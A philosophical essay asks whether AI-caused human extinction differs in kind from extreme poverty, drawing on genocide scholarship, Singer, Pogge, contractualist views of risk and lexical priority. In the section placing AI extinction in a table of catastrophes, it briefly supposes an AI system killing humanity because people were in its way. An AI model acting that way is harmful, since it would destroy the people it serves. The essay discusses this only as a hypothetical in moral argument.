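The philosopher Laurence Thomas argued that the Holocaust did not cut Jews off from Judaism, because its central traditions endured. Card answers that a tradition's survival somewhere is little evidence that a particular survivor could still take part in it. A hidden child who grew up as a Christian in a stranger's house may have had no connection to it. *Social death and the loss of a 'world' (2017)* supports her with interviews with people from Darfur and the Nuba Mountains in Sudan, for whom the idea of social death helped describe what they had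 lost.

Card holds that genocide is ethically distinct from other mass murder, but on whether this harm makes it worse, she says only that she wants to question the assumption that it doesn't. That is much weaker than claiming that genocide is worse in kind, so anyone who cites her to show that no amount of other suffering could be as bad as genocide overstates her position.

### Is genocide the "crime of crimes"?

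Courts have been inconsistent about whether genocide is worse than other crimes. In *Prosecutor v. Kambanda* (1998), the UN's International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda sentenced Jean Kambanda, the country's former prime minister, to life in prison for his part in the massacre of more than 800,000 people, most of them Tutsis. The judges called genocide the "crime of crimes" because of the special intent it requires, and people who rank genocide above everything else often quote the phrase. But two paragraphs earlier, the judges had written that they found it difficult to rank genocide against crimes against humanity, which are grave acts such as murder and persecution in a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. They also noted that the maximum sentence was the same for both.

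The tribunal's appeal judges later rejected the ranking in another case, agreeing with two defendants that there was no hierarchy among the crimes in the tribunal's statute. However, they treated "crime of crimes" as a general remark that had not affected the sentence, so the phrase remained in use.

The dispute had practical consequences in Darfur, in western Sudan. By early 2005, government forces and allied militias had burned villages across the region, and 1.65 million people were displaced within Darfur. The Security Council had asked a commission to find out whether this was genocide. The commission found large-scale killing and thought the victims could count as a protected group, but it did not find a government policy to destroy that group.

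The commission inferred this from what the attackers did when they could have killed everyone. After occupying a cluster of villages called Wadi Saleh, attackers executed 22 people they had picked out and 205 young men they accused of being rebels, but did not kill about 800 others. In another attack, militiamen shot a man who resisted when they tried to take his only camel, but only beat his brother, who gave up 200 camels without a fight. The commission concluded that those who planned the attacks on villages mainly wanted to drive people from their homes and deprive the rebels of support. It added that the crimes in Darfur "may be no less serious and heinous than genocide".

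Many readers missed that sentence. Bosco's *Crime of Crimes* (2005) collected headlines from the following days, including one saying that the report "clears Sudan government of genocide". Crisis Group's *Genocide or crime?* (2005) complained that this part of the finding had received the most attention, to the delight of the government in Khartoum, which the report had accused of mass murder.

The historian A. Dirk Moses argues in *The Problems of Genocide* (2021) that ranking genocide above other crimes "blinds us" to other ways in which states kill civilians, such as bombing, blockades and sanctions. He gives the example of Yemen, where Western governments that were quick to invoke genocide elsewhere stayed quiet about the Saudi blockade of a port. By one count he cites, the blockade led to 85,000 children starving to death. He argues that states do these things in pursuit of "permanent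 security", the unattainable goal of being safe from every threat. He would make that pursuit a crime in place of genocide.

Moses also asks why the killers' intention should matter so much, since it makes no difference to civilians whether their killers have genocidal or military aims. This is hard to dispute for the civilians who die, but intention matters a great deal to a judge deciding what someone deserves, and to anyone still alive. An army that wants to end a rebellion may stop once it is over, whereas killers who want a people gone have a reason to continue until nobody is left.

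Moses's argument is about violence by states, and he doesn't extend it to deaths from disease. But it raises a difficulty for the four-step argument, which treats the special status of genocide as obvious. If Moses is right, some of that status comes from lawyers and diplomats, and it has led people to neglect other deaths. Ranking extinction highest could similarly lead people to neglect poverty.

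In *The Holocaust, Genocide, and the Origins of the Commensurability Problem*, Moses discusses a critic, Glazer, who complained that the concept of genocide creates a false equivalence by putting very different cases of mass death under one word.

### Four catastrophes with 500,000 deaths each

Real genocides differ from other disasters in too many ways at once, so it helps to invent four catastrophes that each kill 500,000 people.

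| | A whole people dies out | The dead come from many peoples, all of which survive |
|---|---|---|
| Someone kills them on purpose | A government murders all 500,000 members of a people in order to be rid of it | A government murders 500,000 people from many different peoples |
| Nobody intends the deaths | A volcano erupts and kills all 500,000 members of a people | Malaria kills 500,000 people from many different peoples |

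The number of deaths is the same in every cell, so it can't explain why we judge them differently. The left-hand column shows what intent adds. In both of its cells a people and its language are gone, but only the murders give us someone to blame. The bottom row shows what the loss of a people adds, because nobody is to blame for either the eruption or the malaria. (The top row is a less clean comparison. A people dies out in one cell and not in the other, but the aims of the two governments differ as well.)

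Many people will think the eruption is a worse loss than the malaria deaths. Lemkin would have a reason to agree, since the world loses a culture only in the eruption. It is less clear what Card's account implies, because the eruption leaves no survivors to live on without their people.

It seems that the loss of a people matters in addition to the deaths, but that enough other deaths could outweigh it. Suppose a government has one fleet of aircraft. It can either evacuate a people of 500 from an island before a volcano erupts or fly out medicine that will save 500,000 children from malaria. If a people's survival had lexical priority, meaning that no number of other deaths could outweigh its loss, the government would have to evacuate the island and let the children die. I doubt that many people think it should, even among those who would save the islanders if the numbers were equal.

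Intent doesn't produce a difference in kind here either. If the volcano were instead an army about to murder the islanders, most people would still save the children. They might also insist that nobody may ever commit genocide, whatever good would come of it. These views are consistent because an absolute ban on committing genocide restricts what we may do, but doesn't imply that preventing a genocide takes priority over preventing any number of other deaths.

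A defender of the four-step argument could say that the difference in kind requires both intent and the loss of a people, so it appears only when killers set out to destroy a people and succeed. This may be closest to what people feel about genocide. But then extinction shares that difference only if it is also brought about on purpose, which would put it in the top left cell.

### AI extinction and extreme poverty in the table

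If AI killed everyone by accident, the event would belong in the bottom left with the eruption, though it would kill more than 16,000 times as many people. It would be only partly analogous to genocide, because the group would be lost without anyone intending it.

AI extinction would move up a row if a person used an AI system to kill everyone on purpose, because that would be deliberate killing on the largest possible scale. A system that killed us because we were in its way would be harder to place. It might plan our deaths without targeting humanity "as such", which would raise a question similar to the dispute over Stalin's grain. Philosophers also disagree about whether a machine can have intentions it could be blamed for.

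The people who built the system would be easier to judge. On Card's definition, a mass killing can be genocidal if it was reasonably foreseeable that it would destroy a group that shapes its members' identity. Developers who could foresee extinction might then be guilty of something like genocide even if they wanted no one to die. Recklessness on that scale would need to be compared separately with the claim that rich countries inflict poverty on poor ones.

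Extreme poverty mostly belongs in the bottom right of the table with malaria, because it affects people from many nations and ethnic groups, nearly all of which will survive it. But some cases belong elsewhere. A government that takes a minority's land and food to destroy the group commits genocide by making people poor, which is why the Convention mentions conditions of life. Hardship can also end a community without any such plan. *Feminist Perspectives on Global Warming, Genocide, and Card's Theory of Evil (2009)* applies Card's idea to Alaskan villages whose residents have to leave because of erosion and melting sea ice, and argues that failing to help them keep their cultural identities can be thought of as genocidal.

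In the typical case, then, accidental extinction and extreme poverty are both in the bottom row. They differ in the number of deaths and in whether a group is lost, but not in intent, which the Rwanda judges gave as the reason genocide is unique.

### Can humanity be a group in this sense?

So the analogy depends on treating humanity as the group that is lost. This doesn't work in law, because humanity is not a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. *International Criminal Law and the Future of Humanity* argues that omnicide, the intentional destruction of humanity, is not a special case of either genocide or crimes against humanity and needs its own convention. In *Endangering Humanity*, McKinnon proposes a different new crime, "postericide", for intentional or reckless conduct that is fit to bring about near extinction.

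Even if the law changed, the concept of genocide would be hard to apply to human extinction, because the groups in the Convention exist alongside other groups. Killers pick out some people and spare others, and the commission on Darfur thought it important that attackers and victims had come to see each other as "Arab" and "African". A man who wants to kill all human beings, including himself, spares nobody. An AI system could single out humans as a group because it isn't human, but an accident would not involve singling anyone out.

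Lemkin's explanation of the loss is a bigger problem for the four-step argument. He thought that when a people dies, the rest of the world suffers a loss. That reason doesn't apply to human extinction, because nobody would be left to suffer the loss. A defender can still say that the end of humanity would be a loss even so, but that is a further-loss view, and it needs arguments that the horror of genocide doesn't provide.

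Card's account also changes when there are no survivors, because nobody would live on as a stranger to their own language or be born into a culture that others had destroyed. But her point that some of our most vital interests concern what happens after we die, and that killers can defeat those interests too, still applies. A grandmother who has taught her grandchildren a language that only a few thousand people speak wants it to outlive her. Extinction would defeat that wish and the similar wishes of nearly everyone else alive, while poverty usually leaves people with some hope for their descendants. Extinction resembles genocide in this respect, but the likeness has a limit, as does the loss Scheffler describes.

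Schott (2011) argues in *War Rape, Natality and Genocide* that the central harm of genocide is an assault on "natality", the philosopher Hannah Arendt's term for our capacity to begin something new by being born. Schott was writing about rape and forced pregnancy in war, but her account may extend to extinction better than Card's does, because extinction would end natality altogether.

Putting extinction in a class of its own also has the odd effect of making genocide a "local" disaster. Nick Bostrom classed it that way in his 2002 essay on existential risks, because humanity would survive the annihilation of one people. In the same essay he called even world wars and great plagues "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". *Calamity Theory*, a critique of this way of thinking, calls it callous and argues that genocide threatens the whole species, because its perpetrators want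 to change what it means to be human.

That reply uses the word "existential" very loosely, since humanity has survived every genocide. But the critics have found a problem with the four-step argument. If only extinction is in the top class, then genocide is in the lower class with poverty and can't serve as the model for a difference in kind. If genocide is in the top class too, the defender has to say what it shares with accidental extinction but not with poverty. The shared feature can't be intent, because accidental extinction involves none, and it can't be the loss of a people, because the island example shows that such a loss can be outweighed.

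### Why people may abhor genocide more than extinction

The LessWrong post on genocide and omnicide starts with people whose attitude is the reverse of Bostrom's. They are horrified by genocide but lukewarm about extinction. The post suggests that this attitude persists even when they are reminded that "everyone" includes their own family, but it gives no data and says it is based on vibes.

The post's explanation is that people tend to see the world as a zero-sum game, in which one side's loss is always another side's gain. Suppose the victims of a genocide lose 10 points and the killers gain 10. The total is zero, and it is obvious who has wronged whom. In an extinction, both sides lose 10, for a total of minus 20, which can't happen in a zero-sum game. The post suggests that people who think this way can't make sense of "everyone loses" and would hear it as no change, or perhaps even as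 a fair result, since nobody comes out ahead.

This explanation is clever, but it predicts too much indifference. Most of the Americans whom Schubert and colleagues surveyed called extinction bad, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people see it as no change. Huge crowds also marched against nuclear weapons in the 1980s, many of them precisely because they thought everyone would lose a nuclear war.

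Most people who replied to the post preferred a simpler explanation, that someone commits genocide on purpose while extinction just happens. One compared police killings in the United States, about a thousand a year, with road deaths, which number more than 30,000 but cause far less anger. Another pointed out that fear matters as well as blame, because if the secret police murder your friend, you have to wonder whether you are next, and a car crash doesn't give you that worry.

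The author had considered this and was not convinced. People usually look for someone to blame after a disaster, and most stories about AI killing everyone include plenty of candidates, so the author saw no reason for people to assume it was an innocent accident. One answer in the thread was that people also judge deliberate risk-taking less harshly than deliberate killing. That seems right to me as a description. Drunk drivers, for example, go to prison, but usually for less time than murderers.

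Another reply was that genocide is more familiar than extinction. Every adult knows that murder is real, and genocide is murder many times over. Most of us know extinction only from films and dinosaur bones, so it seems fictional by comparison. It may also seem too big to stop. If this is right, the gap in how people react to the two could shrink as they get used to the idea of extinction, and a name might help. The New Institute's *What is hope to you?*, an interview about postericide, argues that a law against it would be valuable less for punishing people than for giving an idea a place in our moral thinking, as the word "genocide" did.

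I suspect that intent and unfamiliarity explain more than zero-sum thinking does, though none of these explanations has been properly tested. In a simple test, researchers could describe extinction to some people as a deliberate attack and to others as an accident, then ask both groups to compare it with a genocide. If only the deliberate version horrified people as much as genocide, that would suggest their horror is mostly about wrongdoing, and we could infer little from it about how bad an accident would be. If people reacted weakly to both versions, unfamiliarity would be the better explanation, and those who say we underrate extinction would have a stronger case.

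## A child left to drown and a risk imposed on everyone

Accidental extinction would not be murder, but some people could have prevented it, and the same is true of much extreme poverty. A defender of the four-step argument could therefore compare the wrongs involved instead of the losses, and argue that AI developers put everyone's life in danger while people who ignore poverty merely fail to help. But Peter Singer thinks failing to help is a serious wrong, and Thomas Pogge thinks the rich do more than fail to help.

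### Singer's pond

Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, wrote about nine million refugees from East Bengal, now Bangladesh. Keeping them alive for a year would cost about £464 million, and the whole world had given £65 million. Britain had given £14.75 million, while its share of the cost of developing Concorde, a supersonic airliner, had already passed £275 million. His argument runs roughly as follows:

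1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant, we ought to do it.
3. By giving to famine relief, people in rich countries can prevent such suffering and death without sacrificing anything morally significant.
4. So they ought to give, and it is wrong not to.

Singer doesn't argue for the first premise, which few people would dispute. He supports the second with an example. If you walk past a shallow pond and see a child drowning, you ought to wade in, because muddy clothes are trivial compared with a child's death.

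The principle is more radical than it looks because it takes no account of distance. It also applies equally whether you are the only person who could help or one of millions. You would still have to pull the child out of the pond if other people were standing around doing nothing. Someone might reply that if everyone gave £5 there would be enough for the refugees, so nobody has to give more than £5. Singer answers that this follows only if everyone does give £5, and they don't.

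The third premise is a factual claim about what donations achieve. It can be false for a particular charity, and the cost of saving a life varies greatly between charities.

The usual objection to the conclusion is that it is too demanding. You rescue the child in the pond once, but global poverty puts another child in danger every day, and someone who has already helped a hundred times may feel entitled to stop. The second premise partly allows for this, since at some point another donation would mean sacrificing something morally significant. Singer also has a stronger version, which lets you stop only when you would sacrifice something of comparable moral importance. That could mean giving until you were nearly as badly off as the people you were helping. He admits that hardly anyone lives this way but denies that this counts against the argument, and he quotes Thomas Aquinas, who held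 that the rich owe the poor whatever they have in excess.

Nothing in the argument is specific to poverty. Extinction would also be very bad, so the same principle would apply if a donation could help prevent it at little cost. But the pond example has only one child in it, so it doesn't involve choosing between emergencies. The principle is that we should give up luxuries to prevent very bad things, and it provides no way to decide which to prevent first.

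### Pushing a child in

Most people think it is worse to push a child into a pond than to leave one there. Philosophers call this the distinction between doing and allowing harm. You probably don't have to give up a leg to rescue a stranger's child, but you may not drown a stranger's child to save your leg. It takes more to justify breaking the duty not to harm than the duty to rescue.

You can believe that pushing a child into a pond is worse than walking past one who is drowning and still agree with Singer, whose argument requires only that walking past is wrong. So if AI developers endanger people while the rest of us merely fail to help the poor, there is a real moral difference between the two.

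In his 2002 book *World Poverty and Human Rights* and later work, Pogge argues that the rich do more than fail to help. He says their governments shape global rules that foreseeably keep people poor when other feasible rules would not. For example, a group that seizes power in a poor country can sell the country's oil and borrow in its name, and foreign buyers and banks treat the deals as binding. This rewards coups and leaves the population with the debts. Rich countries have also used tariffs and farm subsidies to keep out goods that poor countries could sell. Pogge concludes that citizens of rich countries take part in "the largest, though not the gravest, crime against humanity ever committed".

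The main objection is that countries are poor mostly for domestic reasons, such as corruption, bad policy or civil war. The political philosopher John Rawls held a similar view. South Korea was very poor in 1960 and is rich now, while other countries stayed poor under much the same global rules. Those rules don't easily explain why some countries were held back and others were not.

Pogge answers with the example of a school class. Some pupils do better than others with the same teacher, so talent and effort must matter. But a better teacher might still have raised everyone's marks. Similarly, differences between countries show that domestic causes matter, but they don't rule out global ones. Global rules also affect domestic causes, since a dictator who can sell his country's oil can afford an army.

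This is a good answer to the claim that global rules play no part, but it doesn't show how large their part is, and Pogge's argument depends on its being large. In *Do We Owe the Global Poor Assistance or Rectification?* (2005), Mathias Risse argues that the global order does not harm the poor and deserves credit for considerable improvements in their lives. The decline in extreme poverty since 1990 gives his view some support, because exports contributed a lot to China's growth.

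Part of the disagreement is about what to compare the present with. The world has done very well compared with 1800, when nearly everyone was poor. Pogge compares it with how things would be under other rules we could have now, and by that standard past improvement doesn't excuse the current rules. A slaveholder who fed his slaves a little better each year would still be wronging them. Pogge seems right about the standard, but his charge then depends on what would happen under rules that nobody has tried.

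Some critics also deny that ordinary citizens share the blame for what their governments negotiate, and even if they do, one voter's share is tiny. Pogge's argument therefore makes the two wrongs more alike but not equivalent, since the head of an AI company can decide not to train a system, while no shopper can change the rules on oil sales.

### What a developer would be guilty of

The same harm can involve different degrees of fault. A driver who steers at a pedestrian intends to hit them. One who sees a crowded crossing and speeds through it, hoping to miss everyone, is reckless. One who doesn't notice a crossing that a careful driver would have noticed is negligent.

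A developer who builds a system that kills everyone probably won't have intended to, but the leading companies could hardly claim to have been merely negligent, because they know of the danger. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the 2023 Statement. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI and did not sign the Statement, said in February 2025 that there was a 20 per cent chance of "annihilation". In September 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a 25 per cent chance that things would go "really, really badly".

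These figures are guesses. Amodei's wording could cover disasters that leave survivors, and both men were talking about AI in general, so neither figure estimates the risk from one company's next system. But the figures are evidence of what the speakers believed, and whether someone is reckless depends on what they believe about the risk.

A reckless person takes a serious risk without a good enough reason, so knowing about a risk isn't enough to make someone reckless. An ambulance driver who runs a red light knows it is dangerous and may still be doing the right thing. Whether the developers are reckless therefore depends partly on their reasons.

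The most common reason developers give for building a risky AI system is that someone else would build it anyway. On its own this is a poor excuse, which we wouldn't accept from a hired killer. A better version is that everyone is safer if a careful company leads than if a careless one does. If so, the developer is more like a passenger who grabs the wheel of a runaway bus. But several competing companies can all claim this, and they can't all be the most careful. Each also stands to make a lot of money if people believe it.

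### Risks that nobody agreed to

A surgeon may take a serious risk with your life because you agreed to it, but nobody has asked the 8.3 billion people whom an AI system might kill. Their lack of consent is not a decisive objection to building the system, because requiring everyone's consent would prohibit far too much. It would rule out air travel, for example, since planes sometimes crash on people on the ground and an airline can't get permission from all of them.

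This is especially difficult for contractualists, who think an act is wrong if we can't justify it to each person it affects. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that principles that forbid adding up different people's harms and benefits work only in a few odd cases, and would rule out all action if we applied them to ordinary activities that carry some risk to others.

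In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) tries to solve this problem. His argument is independent of his other argument that humanity is valuable for its own sake. In one of his examples, a million children will die of a virus unless they are vaccinated. The first vaccine would save all of them but paralyse one of each child's legs. The second gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1 per cent chance of dying, so we can expect about 1,000 children to die.

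On the "ex post" approach, we look only at outcomes. Those children have a much stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg, so we should choose the first vaccine. On Frick's "ex ante" approach, we compare what each child could expect before anyone knew who would be unlucky. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, illustrates this by supposing that a healthy life is worth 10, death 0, and life with a paralysed leg 8. The first vaccine then gives each child 8, while the second gives each child an expected 0.999 × 10, or 9.99. If we chose the second, we could tell every child, including those who go on to die, that we did what was best for them given what we knew.

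A developer might hope to say the same to everyone on Earth. Suppose, for illustration, that building a system carries a 5 per cent chance of killing us all. A healthy twenty-year-old with sixty years left would lose three years on average (0.05 × 60). For the gamble to be in her interest, the benefits in the other 95 per cent of cases would have to be worth at least 3.2 extra years to her. An eighty-five-year-old with five years left would need only about three months. Contractualists give most weight to the person with the strongest complaint, so the developer would have to justify the gamble to the young.

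The AI system may also differ from the vaccine because all the children would die without the vaccine, whereas most of us are not about to die for lack of more advanced AI. The developer has to compare building now with every other option, including spending another ten years on safety. If waiting would remove most of the danger and keep most of the benefit, the developer's claim to have done what was best for us would be false.

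Rüger thinks Frick's approach permits too much. In one of his cases, a villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes. You can let him shoot at the one box made of weak glass, killing the person inside, or at the 25 made of heavy glass, leaving those hostages alive but slightly disfigured, with a well-being of 9.5 out of 10. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, you should save her. But if the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weak box, so letting the villain shoot at it gives each an expected well-being of 9.62, against 9.52 for the other option. On Frick's approach, you should then let the person in the weak box die. Rüger can't see why painting over the glass should matter, and it is hard to disagree.

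His objection is weaker when applied to a risk of extinction. In the opaque boxes case, one hostage dies so that the others can avoid a lesser harm, though we don't know which one. If AI killed everyone, no survivors would benefit at the victims' expense. But if a system might kill only some people while enriching the rest, the objection would apply in full.

The alternatives have problems too. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes a dilemma. If contractualists judge by actual outcomes, they can hardly justify the risks that most public policy creates, but if they judge only by expected outcomes, it is unclear how they differ from people who simply add up costs and benefits. Jussi Suikkanen combines the two approaches by counting both the harms that occur and the risks people live under. On his view, we would have a complaint against developers even if nothing went wrong,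 because we would have spent years in danger.

Compensation can make some risks easier to justify, as when an airline pays the families of people killed in its crashes. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante approach can't explain why such victims should be compensated, which is a problem for Frick. Whichever approach is right, compensation couldn't make a risk of extinction easier to justify, because nobody would be left to pay or receive it.

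None of this makes extinction different in kind. Suppose one company exposes each of 8.3 billion people to a separate 0.1 per cent chance of death, and another takes a 0.1 per cent chance of killing everyone at once. The first will almost certainly kill about 8.3 million people, while the second will probably kill nobody. On Frick's approach, each person has the same complaint against both companies, because each faces the same risk. Someone who thinks the second company acts far worse has to appeal to what would be lost if humanity ended, rather than to the wrong of endangering people.

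### The developer, the government and the donor

Suppose three people know that an AI system has a small but real chance of killing everyone and that children are dying of malaria. One runs the company building the system, one is a minister who could regulate it, and one is a donor who has harmed nobody.

The developer's first duty is not to create the danger. This comes before any duty to help the poor, and she can't buy her way out of it. If her system carries a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8.3 billion people, the expected deaths come to 8,300. She might save 10,000 children by giving her profits to a malaria charity, and on a simple count she would be ahead. But we don't let a man run someone over because he has paid for two life-saving operations. The people she endangers could ask why their lives should pay for her good deeds, even if they admire the deeds. (It is a different matter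 if the system itself would benefit the people it endangers.)

Her duty still has limits. If it ruled out any chance of extinction, however small, it would have the same flaw as giving extinction lexical priority, and developing almost any new technology would violate it. Whether she meets the duty depends on how large the danger is, what precautions she has taken and what the people exposed would gain. It would be very hard to meet at odds close to those Musk and Amodei gave.

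The minister hasn't built the system, but his job includes protecting people from those who would harm them. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) bases an international obligation to regulate AI on the right to life. That is a sensible starting point, but it doesn't make AI a higher priority than poverty. The UN's Human Rights Committee, which interprets the right, said in 2018 that protecting life can also require states to act on hunger and extreme poverty.

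The developer's wrong does give the minister a reason to forbid it, and a view about who should bear the burden of proof. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that supporters of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking, should have to show that its risks are manageable, rather than opponents having to show that they are not. The paper bases this on the disputable claim that general intelligence may not have been good for our own species. We don't need that claim to reach the same conclusion, because we already expect a drug company to show that its pills are safe before selling them.

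A government can treat one wrong as worse than another and still spend less on preventing it. Governments punish murder more severely than careless driving, for example, but may spend more on road safety if that saves more lives. A licensing law for AI companies would cost little compared with a national aid budget, so the minister can treat reckless development as the worse wrong without cutting aid to the poor. When he does have to choose between funding AI inspectors and funding clinics, he has to compare what each would achieve.

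The donor's position is different because she isn't endangering anyone, so she has no dangerous project to stop. Whether she pays for malaria nets or AI safety research, she is helping people whom someone or something else threatens. If one child slipped into a pond and someone pushed another child into a second pond, whoever pushed the child did something terrible. But a passer-by who can reach only one of them has no strong reason to prefer the child who was pushed. If there were five children in the pond where the first child slipped, she should go there.

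Stopping a wrong may be worth something extra, and a rescue may discourage people from pushing. A donor could give AI safety a little more weight for these reasons, but the extra weight would have to be enormous to outweigh saving four additional children.

A person who has done wrong may sometimes have to attend to something else before repairing the wrong. *If contractualism, then AMF*, a piece by the research organisation Rethink Priorities about which causes donors should support, gives an example. Bill has maliciously broken Ann's window, and he can either mend it or save a stranger, Carl, from a slow and agonising death. He owes Ann the repair, but he should save Carl. If Bill may put saving Carl ahead of repairing damage he caused himself, a donor who caused no damage can hardly have to put righting every wrong ahead of relieving every misfortune.

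Rethink Priorities argues that contractualism generally favours malaria nets over reducing the risk of extinction. Suppose Amy has a 50 per cent chance of dying in the next hour, 200 other people each have a 1 per cent chance, and we can remove either Amy's risk or everyone else's. Helping the 200 would prevent two expected deaths, while helping Amy would prevent half of one. But Amy's claim is fifty times as strong as anybody else's, so a contractualist would probably help her. A child at high risk of malaria is a bit like Amy, while a donation to prevent extinction usually reduces each person's risk by a tiny amount.

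Even a contractualist would favor work on AI if the risk is high enough and a donation reduces it enough. The comparison with Amy also overstates the case for nets, because a charity can't tell which children would have died without one, and each child's risk falls by much less than half. Still, although contractualism takes wrongs to individuals very seriously, its advice to a donor depends on how much she can help each person, not on which threat involves the greater wrongdoing.

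Pogge's argument weakens the case for putting extinction first because of the wrong involved. If he is right, most rich donors have harmed someone and benefit from unjust trade rules, while very few are building dangerous AI. A donor who wanted to address her own wrongs first would then have a reason to start with poverty.

The fact that it is wrong to endanger everyone can therefore make extinction the first priority for the people creating the risk, and it gives governments a strong reason to stop them. But it can't determine where someone outside the industry should send a hundred dollars. An engineer at an AI company who gives away a tenth of her salary is in both positions. She has to ask whether she should be doing her job at all, and no donation will settle that question. When she decides where the money should go, she is choosing between ways of helping, like any other donor.

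## Ending extreme poverty for certain or removing a small chance of extinction

A malaria net protects a child from a disease that will kill hundreds of thousands of children this year, while AI safety research protects people from an extinction that may never happen. To see how much this difference matters, imagine you can press only one of two buttons. The poverty button ends extreme poverty for certain, and the extinction button removes a probability p that AI will kill everyone. Neither costs anything and you caused neither problem, so the choice depends only on how bad the two harms are and how large p is.

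### When extinction is certain

If p is 1, everyone dies unless you press the button that prevents extinction. The choice is easy, because ending poverty would do little even for the poor, who would die with everyone else. Someone who thinks extinction is ten times as bad as today's poverty would make the same choice as someone who thinks no amount of poverty could be as bad. To find out whether extinction differs in kind from poverty, we have to increase the amount of poverty and see whether the answer ever changes.

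Philosophers often test claims like this with a series of small steps. Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin use a series of pains, and *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* sets out their three claims. The first is that any pain is better than one that is slightly milder but lasts much longer. The second is that pains range from agony to very mild discomfort, with many small steps in between. The third is that mild discomfort for any length of time is better than agony for a significant time. These claims seem to clash. Suppose you swap a year of agony for a slightly milder pain that lasts ten years, and keep making swaps like this until you reach mild discomfort. By the first claim, every swap makes things worse, yet by the third, the discomfort you end up with is better than the agony you started with.

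Rachels and Temkin conclude that "better than" is not transitive, so A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Others would rather reject the claim that mild discomfort can never add up to something worse than agony. Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve found a gap in the argument, which they compare to Zeno's paradox of Achilles and the tortoise. If the steps keep getting smaller, they can continue forever without reaching mild discomfort, but this can't happen if the steps are a fixed size.

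For extinction, each step can be one year of humanity's future. Suppose humanity would otherwise last another billion years, and that this century contains as many poor people as we like. You can spare a trillion of them from extreme poverty, but humanity will then end one year sooner. That seems well worth it. You can then spare another trillion by giving up another year, and so on. If every trade is worth making, then after nearly a billion trades humanity ends when this century does, nobody alive this century is in extreme poverty, and the result is better than where you started. So some amount of extreme poverty would be as bad as early extinction.

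A defender of lexical priority has to say that the trade-offs end somewhere, but needn't name an exact year. Similarly, removing grains from a heap of sand one at a time eventually leaves no heap, although no single grain seems to make the difference. Thomas (2021), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, argues that vagueness might often be the most natural diagnosis of arguments like these. Vagueness would explain why we can't find the break, but within some range of years, an extra year of human history would still have to go from being worth a limited amount of poverty to being worth any amount of it.

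The defender could instead say that the badness of poverty levels off. Suppose each lost year of human history counts for 1, while the badness of poverty rises ever more slowly as the number of poor people grows and never reaches 100. Then sparing enough people from poverty can make up for losing one year, or fifty, but no number is enough to make up for losing a hundred. *Value Superiority* (Arrhenius and Rabinowicz 2015) proves that rankings of this type are consistent. One thing can be better than any amount of another even if a series of steps connects the two and no single step involves such a jump. These rankings violate a principle the paper calls independence, which implies that replacing part of a whole with something at least as good never makes the whole worse.

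Arrhenius and Rabinowicz also prove that a weaker jump must occur somewhere in the series, between two neighbours where enough of the better one outweighs any amount of the other, even if they differ only marginally. In the example, a single year separates a loss that poverty relief can make up for from one that it can't. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz think we can either stop believing that some goods are superior in this sense or accept that superiority doesn't require a radical difference in value. Neither response supports the four-step argument, which requires extinction to be radically worse than poverty.

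Levelling off also has a strange effect on how much present poverty matters. Nearly everyone who lived before 1800 was very poor. If their poverty counts towards the limit, the total may already be so close to it that another 811 million poor people hardly matter. If the count starts today instead, how bad a child's hunger is depends on the starting date chosen.

### Misery that is worse than extinction

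Some people who believe in lexical priority give it to suffering. Vinding (2020), in *Lexical views without abrupt breaks*, uses an example from the philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld, who holds that a certain intensity and duration of extreme suffering takes priority over any amount of mild suffering. In Vinding's version, enough stubbed toes could be worse than one second of torment, but some longer period of torment would be worse than any number of them. Simon Knutsson, replying to series arguments against such views, suggests that almost all the forms of transitivity that would make the arguments valid seem intuitively problematic.

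If torment can outweigh any amount of milder harm, perhaps it can outweigh the survival of humanity too. In *Would extinction be so bad?*, Crisp (2021) leaves open whether the planet's continued existence is good, given how much suffering it contains. He accepts that extinction would be bad for many of us, because our lives are good overall, but thinks it could be good for people in the final stages of an agonising illness. In his main example, which the Mises Institute's *Anti-life Ethics* recounts with disbelief, an asteroid is about to wipe out all life and you can press a button to deflect it. Crisp isn't certain that you should.

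Most people would press that button without hesitating. But if humanity could survive only with everyone living in torment, most would prefer extinction, so a great enough harm can outweigh survival.

A defender of the four-step argument can narrow it to say that survival outweighs any amount of poverty but not every amount of torture. This is more plausible, because most people in extreme poverty want to go on living, and it would be insulting to tell them that their lives are worse than nothing. But poverty also causes agony, as when a child starves to death or a man with cancer can't get morphine. If agony is an exception to the priority of survival, so is some of the harm that the poverty button would prevent.

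### When extinction is only possible

These objections aside, lexical priority favors the extinction button whether p is one half, one in a thousand or one in a trillion. If survival scores 1 and extinction 0, the poverty button has an expected score of 1 − p and the extinction button has 1, so the extinction button ranks higher whenever p is above zero. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005), in *Value and Unacceptable Risk*, make the general point that if we compare gambles by their expected value on the more important dimension, any loss on that dimension, however small, decides the comparison.

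*Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer 2010) uses an example to show how extreme it is to put any chance of a higher good ahead of all lesser goods. Parfit once suggested that nothing of lower quality could make up for losing one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music. Suppose a donor who agrees can give either to a poverty charity, which will greatly improve many lives that are now barely worth living, or to an art school, which might produce a masterpiece. If any chance of a masterpiece comes first, all charitable money should go to art, because almost anyone has some chance of producing one with enough training and pay. Likewise, if any reduction in extinction risk comes first, no charitable money should go to the poor as long as another dollar could lower that risk at all.

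Someone could avoid this by applying lexical priority only when p is exactly 1. But nobody is ever completely certain that extinction is coming, so the priority would never apply.

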